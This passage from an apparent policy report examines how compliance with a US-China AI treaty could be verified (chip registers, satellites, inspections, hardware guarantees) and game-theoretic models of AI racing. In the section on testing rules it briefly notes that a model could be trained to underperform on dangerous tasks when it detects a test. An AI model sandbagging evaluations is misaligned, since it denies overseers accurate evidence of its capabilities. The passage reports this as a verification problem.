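| Method | What it can establish | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | How many new chips exist and where they went | Feasible soon for new chips, weaker for old ones | Moderate |
| Satellites | Where large data centres are | Works now for big sites | Low |
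| Power records | Which buildings use electricity like a data centre | Works now for big sites | Moderate, as utilities must share data |
| On-site inspections | Which chips are on a site and how they are connected | Ready now | High |
| Records of computing work | Whether a declared training run happened as described | Needs more research | High, unless encryption protects the data |
| Monitoring devices outside the chips | What passes between chips, and how hard they are working | Possibly months to design, longer to install widely | Moderate to high |
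| Security features inside chips | What code a chip ran | Basic versions exist, trusted ones are years away | Potentially low in use, but states need access to the design |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whether staff know of a violation | Ready now, but of unknown reliability | Moderate |
| Intelligence agencies | Possible violations of any kind | In use now | High, and without consent |

Monitors could check compliance by tracking advanced AI chips, almost all of which depend on a few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes and packages most of them, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest features. Monitors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through packaging and shipping to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this would work with today's technology,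 because governments could halt production at the few relevant plants if monitoring broke down. Their analysis leaves out political obstacles. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on extinction risk.

Two of those obstacles matter a great deal. Chinese factories make a growing share of Huawei's chips, so China would have to admit monitors to plants that the United States has tried to cripple with sanctions. Investigators would also have to account for millions of chips already in use. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses, but a tenth of them would be enough to fill a very large hidden data centre.

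**Finding data centres.** AI chips give off a lot of heat, and satellites can see the equipment that cools them. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and usually needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for the building. In one small test, a computer program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but a site a tenth as large uses the same sort of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

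Electricity records help because a data centre draws high, steady power day and night, while most offices use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern, so inspectors would mostly use the records to decide where to look. A government could also hide a site deliberately. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

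**Inspections.** Inspectors can visit a site, count its chips and compare them with the register. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this is possible now but labour-intensive, and inspectors can't watch every site continuously. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which compares ways to enforce American export controls, says remote video would be less intrusive once set up. The United States could try such methods on exported chips before relying on them in a treaty.

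Nuclear inspections offer some guidance, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the IAEA's tools for that purpose. The IAEA combines site visits with cameras, satellite images and accounts of nuclear material. It also takes environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium long after someone has moved it, but a chip leaves no such trace after a forbidden training run.

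Counting chips shows how much computing a data centre could do, but not what it was used for. To show that, a developer could keep detailed records of a training run, including copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of the run at random, repeat the calculations and see whether they arrived at the same model. They would also compare the total computing work with the site's power use, to see whether the chips had time for anything else.

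Devices could collect some of this evidence automatically by intercepting data passing between chips or measuring the chips' electricity use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes instead recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust a processor made by the other. This method could provide evidence about a known data centre but can't find an unknown one.

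Some AI chips already have "confidential computing" features, which can run code in a protected area and produce a signed statement identifying that code. A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), would put a small security processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. This processor could report what the chip had done or block work that broke agreed rules.

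China would not trust such a processor just because an American company had made it, nor would the United States trust a Chinese one. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that both countries could design it together. Alternatively, each could make its own, and the device would lock unless the two processors agreed. They also want inspectors in the factory and tests on a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in every thousand, their chance of testing at least one compromised device would be about 10% if there were 100 of them, 63% if there were 1,000, and over 99.9% if there were 10,000. Sampling therefore guards better against a big secret project than a small one, and it works only if the tests can recognise a well-hidden flaw.

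A large secret training run needs engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might reveal it. Whistleblower programmes and confidential interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them among the easiest measures to set up. They may work less well in China, where a person who revealed a state secret to foreign inspectors would risk a long prison sentence or worse. American staff would risk less, so these measures would probably expose American violations more often than Chinese ones. Intelligence agencies would help correct that imbalance, but they may be unwilling to show other countries their evidence.

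### How close is a working system?

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives the clearest overall answer. It concludes that governments could not verify compliance if they tried to regulate computing in data centres immediately, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Verification devices outside the chips might take only months of focused work to design and deploy, according to the report, but new features inside chips would take years to reach enough of the world's data centres.

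Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified. But they warn that until researchers make substantial progress, cheats could probably get around the chips and monitoring devices used to check compliance. Many parts of such a system don't exist yet, and nobody has tested a complete one against a determined government.

Both studies came out in July 2025. Governments have not visibly started work on anything like the scale the studies describe, though Britain's research agency ARIA commissioned the flexHEG study. So Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism about verification is roughly right for the present. Their case for expecting no improvement is much weaker, because they don't engage with the detailed proposals.

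### Does AI have an equivalent of tonnage?

The R Street Institute argued that AI has no equivalent of a warship's tonnage, which naval treaties could limit and other navies could estimate. Dodge and Hochberg argue that the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon, with no change that an inspector could see.

For a cap on training, the amount of compute is a reasonable equivalent. A training run above a given size needs a certain number of chips for a certain time. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at best, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. The number of chips needed to break a cap in 30 days follows from those figures:

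| Cap (operations) | H100s needed to exceed it in 30 days | Approximate power | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1 million | 1,000 MW | Yes |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 100 MW | Very likely |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably, unless someone hid it |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 1 MW | Probably not |

A country could cheat by using fewer chips for longer. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to exceed 10^26 operations and about eight years to exceed 10^27. That gives other countries time to find it if they keep looking.

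Published proposals for capping AI training differ widely in strictness. Four that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The lowest limit is far below what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, so it would restrict American developers the most and be the hardest to check. Claims about whether a cap can be verified should therefore include the limit.

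Tonnage was an imperfect measure of a ship's power, since two ships of equal weight could differ greatly in armour, speed and guns. Compute is an even worse measure of an AI system's power, because software improves much faster than ships did. Dodge and Hochberg's example is still a good objection to a treaty that would allow AI for legal work and ban it for hacking, because inspectors who counted chips couldn't enforce that distinction.

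### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needed 100,000 chips for a month would need 10,000 after a little over two years and 1,000 after about four and a half.

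The parties could then lower the cap to keep the same capabilities out of reach, but they would eventually have to look for buildings that satellites can't distinguish from supermarkets. If they left the cap alone, it would stay easy to check but restrain less and less.

Other changes also weaken the checks. Developers are learning to spread a training run over several sites with slower connections, and the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Models can also become more capable by reasoning for longer when someone uses them. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that longer reasoning can add new abilities without a new training run, so a cap on training would miss them.

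Harack and colleagues think verification could work, even though they deliberately assumed that efficient training across scattered sites would be possible and that algorithms would improve quickly. They can be more optimistic because their system would monitor individual chips, including those in small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that monitoring known chips would stay practical as the cap fell. Finding unknown chips gets much harder, so a country that wants a verifiable cap has good reason to start registering chips early, before small stocks of them matter.

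### Would inspectors learn American secrets?

This objection also helped to defeat the inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. It deserves more weight for AI because a frontier developer's most valuable secrets are its model weights, code and training methods. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that a checking system suitable for road-traffic data might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

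How easily inspectors could check compliance depends on what the treaty requires them to know. A data centre with 20,000 H100s can't exceed 10^26 operations in a month, even at the chips' maximum speed. Inspectors could establish that by counting chips, without looking at anyone's code. But the biggest data centres could easily exceed the cap, and most of them also serve customers. Inspectors there would need more detailed information to tell a forbidden training run from millions of people using a chatbot. The United States has far more of these data centres than China, so American companies would have more to reveal.

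Harack and colleagues describe a way to limit what such checks reveal. While a model trains, a device calculates a short code from the data passing through it. Nobody can reconstruct the data from the code, but anyone who later sees the data can confirm that it matches. The developer then sends the data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together. Computers there confirm the match and run the agreed tests, and only the result leaves the building.

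The neutral data centre doesn't exist, and it would have to resist the best hackers of both governments. OpenAI or Anthropic would be sending its most valuable property to a building that Chinese engineers had helped to design. That seems a lot to ask before anyone has tried it with something less valuable. A developer that had to strengthen its security for such a system would also become harder to steal from, but it could make those improvements without a treaty.

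Even narrow reports can reveal more than the parties intended. Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, thinks a series of such reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how fast a country could assemble its chips in a crisis. China could combine the reports with satellite images and job advertisements, and use future AI systems to extract more from old data. Better analysis therefore makes monitoring both more effective and more dangerous. When either side restricts access to protect its secrets, the other becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access.

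Daley proposes joint tests before any treaty negotiations, to measure what each verification system detects and what confidential information it leaks. These tests would produce better evidence on the trade-secret objection than anyone has now. For now, the objection is strong against any check that needs access to a model's weights or code, but weak against chip registers and satellite monitoring.

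### How much certainty is enough?

No system would catch every violation, so governments would have to decide how much risk to accept. Daley writes that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Technical evidence could not settle the number. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes.

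Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight. That might be acceptable for a treaty that requires little of its parties, but a secretly trained frontier model could be worth so much that a cap on training would need stronger checks than most. Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. If they discovered a forbidden run after the developer had finished and copied the model, they could prove that China had cheated but could not take the model away.

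### Rules on testing and documentation

Under a treaty on common safety standards, inspectors would want to know whether a developer ran the required tests, reported the results honestly and released the same model it tested. Chip counts and satellite images can't show any of this. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, which summarises a brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, includes proper safety testing among the claims that verification should cover.

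Released models are fairly easy to check, because foreign governments can test them directly, as American and British testers did with Kimi K3. Governments can repeat tests on an open-weight model as often as they like, so the leading Chinese developers, which release their weights, are in this respect easier to check than American companies that keep theirs secret. A developer could still train a model to do badly on dangerous tasks when it detects a test. Governments could reduce that risk by keeping some tests secret and changing them often.

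Unreleased models are much harder to check. If a company used a powerful model only for its own research, foreign testers would not have access to it and might not know that it existed. They would need some of the same evidence as for a cap on training, such as records of how the company had used its chips. A treaty that required tests before release would avoid most of this difficulty, but it would not cover models that companies never release.

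Checking compliance with documentation rules mostly requires auditors who can read company records and interview staff, as financial regulators do. A Chinese auditor might approve a false report under pressure from a local government, and foreign officials would struggle to prove it. But a developer would gain little by cheating on documentation, so occasional audits and a way for staff to report abuses may be enough for these rules, though they would be far too weak to enforce a cap on training.

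## Would a binding agreement ease the race or lose it?

Supporters of a binding treaty argue that each country speeds up partly because it can't trust the other to slow down. Both then take risks that neither would take without a rival. A rule that both followed could leave both better off, including the one in the lead. Opponents reply that the rule would restrain only the country that kept its word, and that this country would lose the race. In mathematical models of the dispute, either side can be right, depending mostly on how likely a race is to end in disaster, how bad the disaster would be and how much the winner gains.

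The supporters' argument is mainly about limits on development. It also applies somewhat to a treaty on safety testing, because a developer in a hurry may skip tests, but it hardly applies to a human-rights convention.

### The employees' statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" the frontier of AI development.

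The statement doesn't ask for a slowdown now or mention a treaty, but a treaty that limited development would need tools of this kind. Some signatories clearly had an agreement between governments in mind. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but only a small minority of the workforce signed. One count that thezvi reproduces, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, puts the share at about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind.

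These people have felt the competitive pressure firsthand, though their employers could also gain from a slowdown that made it harder for others to catch up. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement doesn't dispel the fear of losing the lead to China, but it shows that many people at American developers see the lack of common limits as a problem for their own companies.

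### Mutually assured deregulation

Abiri applies similar reasoning to law. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win at AI. If the United States and China each drop a rule for fear of the other, neither gains an advantage and both have fewer safeguards.

Abiri argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers down a great deal, and racing without rules makes a country safer overall. He rejects all three claims. As evidence that leads don't last, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. That is a fair reason not to count on a permanent lead, but it doesn't show that leads soon vanish, because the gap measured in months has since held fairly steady.

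His claim about safety is harder to dismiss. He argues that without rules a country is more exposed to cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation now, to AI-assisted biological weapons later, and eventually to systems nobody can control. Faster AI development by American companies doesn't protect Americans from most of these threats.

If Abiri is right about everything, though, a treaty is hardly necessary. A country that harms itself by deregulating should keep its rules whatever its rivals do. A treaty is most useful to a government that wants to be careful but thinks that being careful alone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

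### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two standard ways of describing such a government's problem.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two partners in crime separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. In a trust game, each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do so, but cooperation can break down if either side loses that confidence.

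A simple example with illustrative numbers shows how an AI race could be either. Suppose two equally capable countries can each race or hold back. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both hold back, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If either races, there is a 15% chance of a disaster worth −C to each country. If only one country races, it wins unless disaster strikes.

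| What happens | What a country gets | If C = 1 | If C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |
| It holds back and its rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |

Racing against a restrained rival beats mutual restraint only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, so C must be below about 2.3. This means the gap between losing and disaster must be less than about 2.3 times the gap between winning and losing.

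Below that level, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries would be better off under a treaty that worked, but each would gain by breaking it. Signing would change nothing unless the treaty also made cheating less attractive.

Above that level, it is a trust game. A country confident that its rival will hold back has no reason to race, so a treaty could last without penalties. But mutual racing is also stable, because if the rival is going to race anyway, the payoff from racing is 0.425 higher than from holding back, however terrible the disaster. So two governments can end up racing even if both are frightened of AI.

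### How much trust, and how much enforcement?

In the example, a treaty has to create less trust when the possible disaster is worse. With C at 4, holding back is the better choice only if the government thinks there is at least a 63% chance that its rival will do the same. With C at 10, a 27% chance is enough.

With C at 1, trust isn't enough, because a cheater gains 0.2 by racing in secret. If inspectors caught the cheater early enough for the honest country to start racing again on equal terms, the cheater would get 0.275 instead of 0.70. A chance of early detection above 47% would therefore make cheating worse than complying, on average. That is much less than the certainty opponents sometimes seem to demand. But inspections would deter cheating only if they caught it early or if some other punishment followed.

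Few people have worked out what that punishment would be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, strongly favour international cooperation but admit that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing it. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point and say that even small violations might require a response. The United States could also offer to lift its chip restrictions as a reward for compliance.

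Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is more pessimistic. He compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and judges that conditions for coordination are worse for AI on most of eight dimensions. On his index of the severity of coordination problems, advanced AI scores higher than climate change or nuclear weapons. Proof-checking software has verified the mathematics, including the index's arithmetic, but the ranking rests on scores that Dasdan assigned using his own judgement.

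### How likely is disaster?

The 15% figure in the example matters at least as much as C. If racing were less dangerous, a disaster would have to be far worse before restraint became stable.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | C above which mutual restraint is stable |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49 |
| 5% | 9 |
| 15% | 2.3 |
| 30% | 0.7 |

Much of the disagreement over which game describes the AI race is about these two numbers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depends on staying ahead of authoritarian powers. A forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, treats this as the prisoner's dilemma argument and rejects it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) also think the race is a trust game. They start from what supporters of racing usually assume, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states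 care most about survival. They argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because a country about to lose might start a war and a country about to win might lose control of its AI.

Researchers at RAND have reached less uniform conclusions. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon examine how states' choices depend on their beliefs about costs and timing and on what they can earn from AI on the way to AGI. Those earnings matter because a country that holds back gives up useful products as well as a chance of winning. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that conditions for cooperation could appear once the model includes existential risks that build up over time.

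### What a lead does for safety

The example assumed equal countries, but the United States is ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), which started this line of research, explains why that might matter. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain level of capability and decides how much of it to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful that team was.

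Suppose two teams each know exactly how capable the other is. The leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the hostility between them. Safety and hostility both run from 0 to 1, and a lead of 1 means the leader could take every precaution and still match a rival that took none. With full hostility, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If hostility falls by half, the rival minds losing less and is less tempted to gamble, so the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%.

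Both sides can use this result. Opponents can argue that a treaty that shrank the American lead without restraining China would make the world more dangerous, because American developers would have less room to be careful. Supporters can argue that an agreement that reduced hostility would help even if it had no other effect. *Racing to the precipice* also found that adding teams can increase the danger, which would be a problem for a treaty between two governments if other countries later caught up.

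### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, extend the idea to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses is less likely to win, but wins safely if it does. Unlike Armstrong and co-authors, they allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of winning.

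They find four possible situations, which they call strategic worlds:

- In Preemption, both countries race, and no other outcome is stable.
- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in the trust game.
- In Safe Harmony, both countries pause out of self-interest.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Their formulas give the cost of disaster, C, at which one world turns into another.

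| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal countries, winner takes all | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 (Trust) | C above 8.9 |
| Same, with more uncertainty about who can build it | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 (Trust) | C above 2.2 |
| Equal countries, winning worth 30% less | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 (Trust) | C above 5.9 |
| Leader has a 90% chance if both act alike, winner takes all | C below 1.0 | 1.0 to 3.7 (Subversion) | C above 3.7 |

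Anything that makes winning less certain or less valuable therefore encourages restraint. The hardest country to persuade is one that is sure superintelligence is close and would bring total dominance.

Subversion, in which the leader pauses while the laggard races, looks like the outcome opponents fear most. In the last row of the table, it lowers the leader's chance of winning from 90% to about 67%. The leader still pauses because it will probably win and would rather not add a 15% chance of disaster. The laggard races because it has little to lose and racing raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%.

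But no treaty causes the leader to pause in this world, and a treaty that actually bound the laggard would help the leader a great deal. With C at 2, the leader's expected payoff is about 0.57 in Subversion and 0.90 if both pause. The laggard gets 0.18 in Subversion and only 0.10 if both pause, so it has good reason to refuse the treaty or cheat. If the United States and China are in this position, with the United States ahead, the United States should want an enforceable treaty more than China does and might have to offer something in return.

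Nobody can say whether they are. The model doesn't measure the lead in months, so a three-month lead can't be placed on its scale. Each country in the model also chooses only once, while real governments can watch each other and change their decisions.

The paper also treats a pause generously. It assumes that pausing removes all the danger and still leaves a country some chance of building superintelligence first, but a real moratorium might last for years without making the technology safe. Two of the authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe. That doesn't affect the algebra, but it is relevant to judging how they chose the assumptions.

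### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two competing companies that can change speed at any time. The two economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each company chooses a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research and public institutions improve at a constant speed, g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the more advanced company stays within what society can handle. Once it exceeds that limit, a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment, and the risk may grow the further it goes. A company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate, β, with its rival's.

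The outcome depends on the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time if they race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is stable and lasting restraint isn't.
- If it is between that and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't.

If α = 2, β = 1 and safety improves at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. A constant hazard of 0.3 is below both, so it leads to racing. If safety improves at 0.9 of the maximum speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard is above both, so it leads to pacing. Companies give up less by holding back when safety research is faster, because they can keep improving their products almost as quickly without taking the risk.

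Below the lower cutoff, both companies earn more when both race than when both hold back, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty would reduce both companies' profits. Opponents of a treaty can fairly use this result, although it ignores the losses a disaster would cause everyone else. Between the cutoffs, both companies would prefer to hold back but could be stuck racing. A treaty could help most there, by giving them a way to hold back together. Above the upper cutoff, they have a strong reason to hold back even without a treaty.

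Fudenberg and Koh also find that when one company is ahead, their version of pacing has the follower race until it catches up, while the leader slows down or stops. The leader accepts this if it values safety more than its lead. An American company might reasonably object to that, and a treaty that slowed both sides equally would avoid the problem. The leader also won't stop if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety, because it would lose too much by waiting. Companies may therefore find it easier to slow down early than in the middle of a crisis.

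### Does transparency help?

Companies often use a model internally before anyone outside knows how good it is. Fudenberg and Koh model this by keeping each company's progress hidden for a fixed time. If the delay is four months and safety improves at half the maximum speed, a cheater can gain two months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing, but it can't undo the cheater's head start.

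At intermediate hazards, companies can pace only if the delay is short enough. At lower hazards they won't pace however short the delay is, and at higher hazards they can pace however long it is. With the same values of α, β and g and a discount rate of 3, raising a constant hazard from 0.7 to 0.9 roughly triples the longest delay companies can tolerate. Evaluators inside the companies, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. No such evaluators work across the American and Chinese industries, and a treaty would need some equivalent.

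*Racing to the precipice* found the opposite, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other. The two results are compatible. In the older model, a team makes one choice and can't respond to a rival, so it uses information mainly to judge how much safety it has to give up to win. In the newer one, a company can use information to catch a cheater and respond. Sharing details of progress could therefore do harm if the two countries were already racing without an agreement, but it would be very useful for keeping an agreement they had made.

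### How much would the winner gain?

All these models depend on how much winning is worth. People who favour racing often assume it is worth an enormous amount, because they expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, or enough power to dominate every other country. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt this and show how the doubt changes the game. Only the ranking of the numbers they use matters, not the exact values.

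| View of the race | Both hold back | Racing alone | Both race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As people who favour racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After also doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy in the last row, which is true only of strict dominance. Racing still pays as much as holding back if the rival holds back, and more if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would still race. This would become a trust game only if the payoff for racing alone fell below 3, which it might if a lone racer also ran a serious risk of disaster.

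Their reasons for doubting a decisive advantage are more convincing than the table. A country slightly ahead in AI might be only slightly stronger and need a far larger lead to dominate anyone. It would still have to turn its software into large numbers of weapons. Rivals could steal its models, and might sabotage or bomb its data centres if they thought they were about to lose. Each of these is easy to imagine when Chinese developers are only months behind.

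However, AI that improves itself could turn a lead of a few months into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress would also make the leading country more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case nobody would win. That makes racing a worse gamble, but it could still succeed, and a government that expects its rival to take the gamble will be frightened.

### Would China race anyway?

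The most important disagreement is about how China would respond to American restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. They think that situation is unrealistic, because a country can influence its rival. If the United States races, Chinese leaders have more reason to believe they must race too.

Two of the same philosophers return to the question with a co-author in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They conclude that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They also point out that a country that starts a race might lose it, which American advocates of racing seldom dwell on.

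In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan for reaching superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute used the plan to argue that a moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. A company's plan isn't national policy, and the institute was discussing a moratorium that bound only the United States. Still, for any treaty to work, Beijing would have to stop companies like Alibaba and give up something those companies clearly want.

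### Which results favour which side?

| Model | Helps supporters | Helps opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Less hostility makes a race safer | A smaller lead makes it more dangerous |
| Roussel and colleagues | Countries pause out of self-interest if a disaster would be bad enough | A laggard may race while the leader pauses |
| Fudenberg and Koh | High risk makes restraint stable | Both sides profit from racing when risk is low, and hidden progress makes restraint harder |
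| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Winning may not bring dominance | Racing is still the best answer to a rival that races |

The models have more in common than this table shows. None of them supports a binding limit on the United States alone when China is sure to race and the danger is small. In all of them, the case for restraint gets stronger as a disaster becomes worse or more likely.

But no model can supply those numbers. Roussel and colleagues took their 15% from surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording, but typical forecasts of extinction itself are around 5%. In the simple example, lowering the estimate from 15% to 5% raises the necessary C from 2.3 to 9. Surveys can't measure C, because it depends on how much worse it would be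 to lose control of AI than to lose to China, and people who agree on every fact about AI could disagree widely about that.

Governments' beliefs matter more here than the truth. Roussel and colleagues think official concern is growing, but much of their evidence from governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including an American executive order that Donald Trump has since revoked. The American and Chinese governments may also disagree. Suppose that in the simple example Chinese leaders put C at 4 and American leaders put it at 1. The United States would race whatever China did. China would prefer mutual restraint, but it would race too once it realised that the United States was going to.

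If two countries are evenly matched, one unworried government is therefore enough to start a race. That government could well be the American one, given how Trump talks about winning. But Beijing has sent mixed signals too, so American negotiators couldn't safely assume that Chinese leaders are more worried.

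## Can voluntary cooperation do the same job?

Most opponents of a binding AI treaty, including the R Street Institute, prefer voluntary cooperation, such as pledges, shared standards and talks. Governments and companies have tried a good deal of this since 2023, and it has worked reasonably well for sharing information and developing tests. There is much less evidence that it can get a company or country to hold back when that would help a rival.

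### The case for voluntary cooperation

Voluntary cooperation can start quickly. Sixteen AI companies agreed to a set of safety commitments in Seoul on 21 May 2024, four days after the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention. The companies could begin at once, while the convention had only one ratification in October 2026. Voluntary standards are also easier to revise. If a new model makes a safety test useless, testers can replace it the following week, whereas an amendment to the Framework Convention needs every party's consent.

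The main advantage of voluntary cooperation for American competitiveness is that participants can quit. If American developers promise to test every model for two weeks before release and lose customers to Chinese developers who don't, they can shorten the tests without breaking any law or asking the Senate. A voluntary promise should therefore leave a company exposed only until it notices that its rivals aren't doing the same, although this doesn't protect it against a rival that cheats in secret.

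The drawback of voluntary cooperation is that a company's rivals can also stop cooperating. A company that would hold back if it could be sure its rivals would too gets little assurance from a pledge they can drop next month.

Voluntary practices can also become law once companies have tried them. Frontier developers began publishing safety frameworks, their plans for handling dangerous capabilities, before any law required it. California's 2025 law on frontier models now requires the largest developers to publish such a framework and follow it.

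### The main instruments

| Instrument | Participants | What participants are supposed to do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | 16 companies, mostly American | Arrange outside testing, protect model weights, label AI content and keep five other promises | Nobody officially |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | Any developer that chooses to follow it | Take 11 steps, such as testing for risks and reporting incidents | The OECD publishes companies' own answers |
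| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, later 20 | Publish a safety framework and stop if risks become intolerable | Nobody officially |
| Network of government AI testing institutes, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | Compare methods and run joint tests | The members themselves |
| Declaration on AI Opportunity, 2026 | More than 20 countries | Favour innovation over restriction | Nobody |
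| US-China dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | The two governments | Exchange views and communicate about incidents | Nobody |

The Seoul commitments are the strictest of these on paper. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. This limits development, but each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models have reached it.

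The Hiroshima code is broader and less demanding. The OECD has given companies a common questionnaire about how they apply it, and about 20 organisations answered in the first round in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. No leading Chinese developer did. The OECD doesn't verify the answers, but the common format makes it easier to see what a company has left out.

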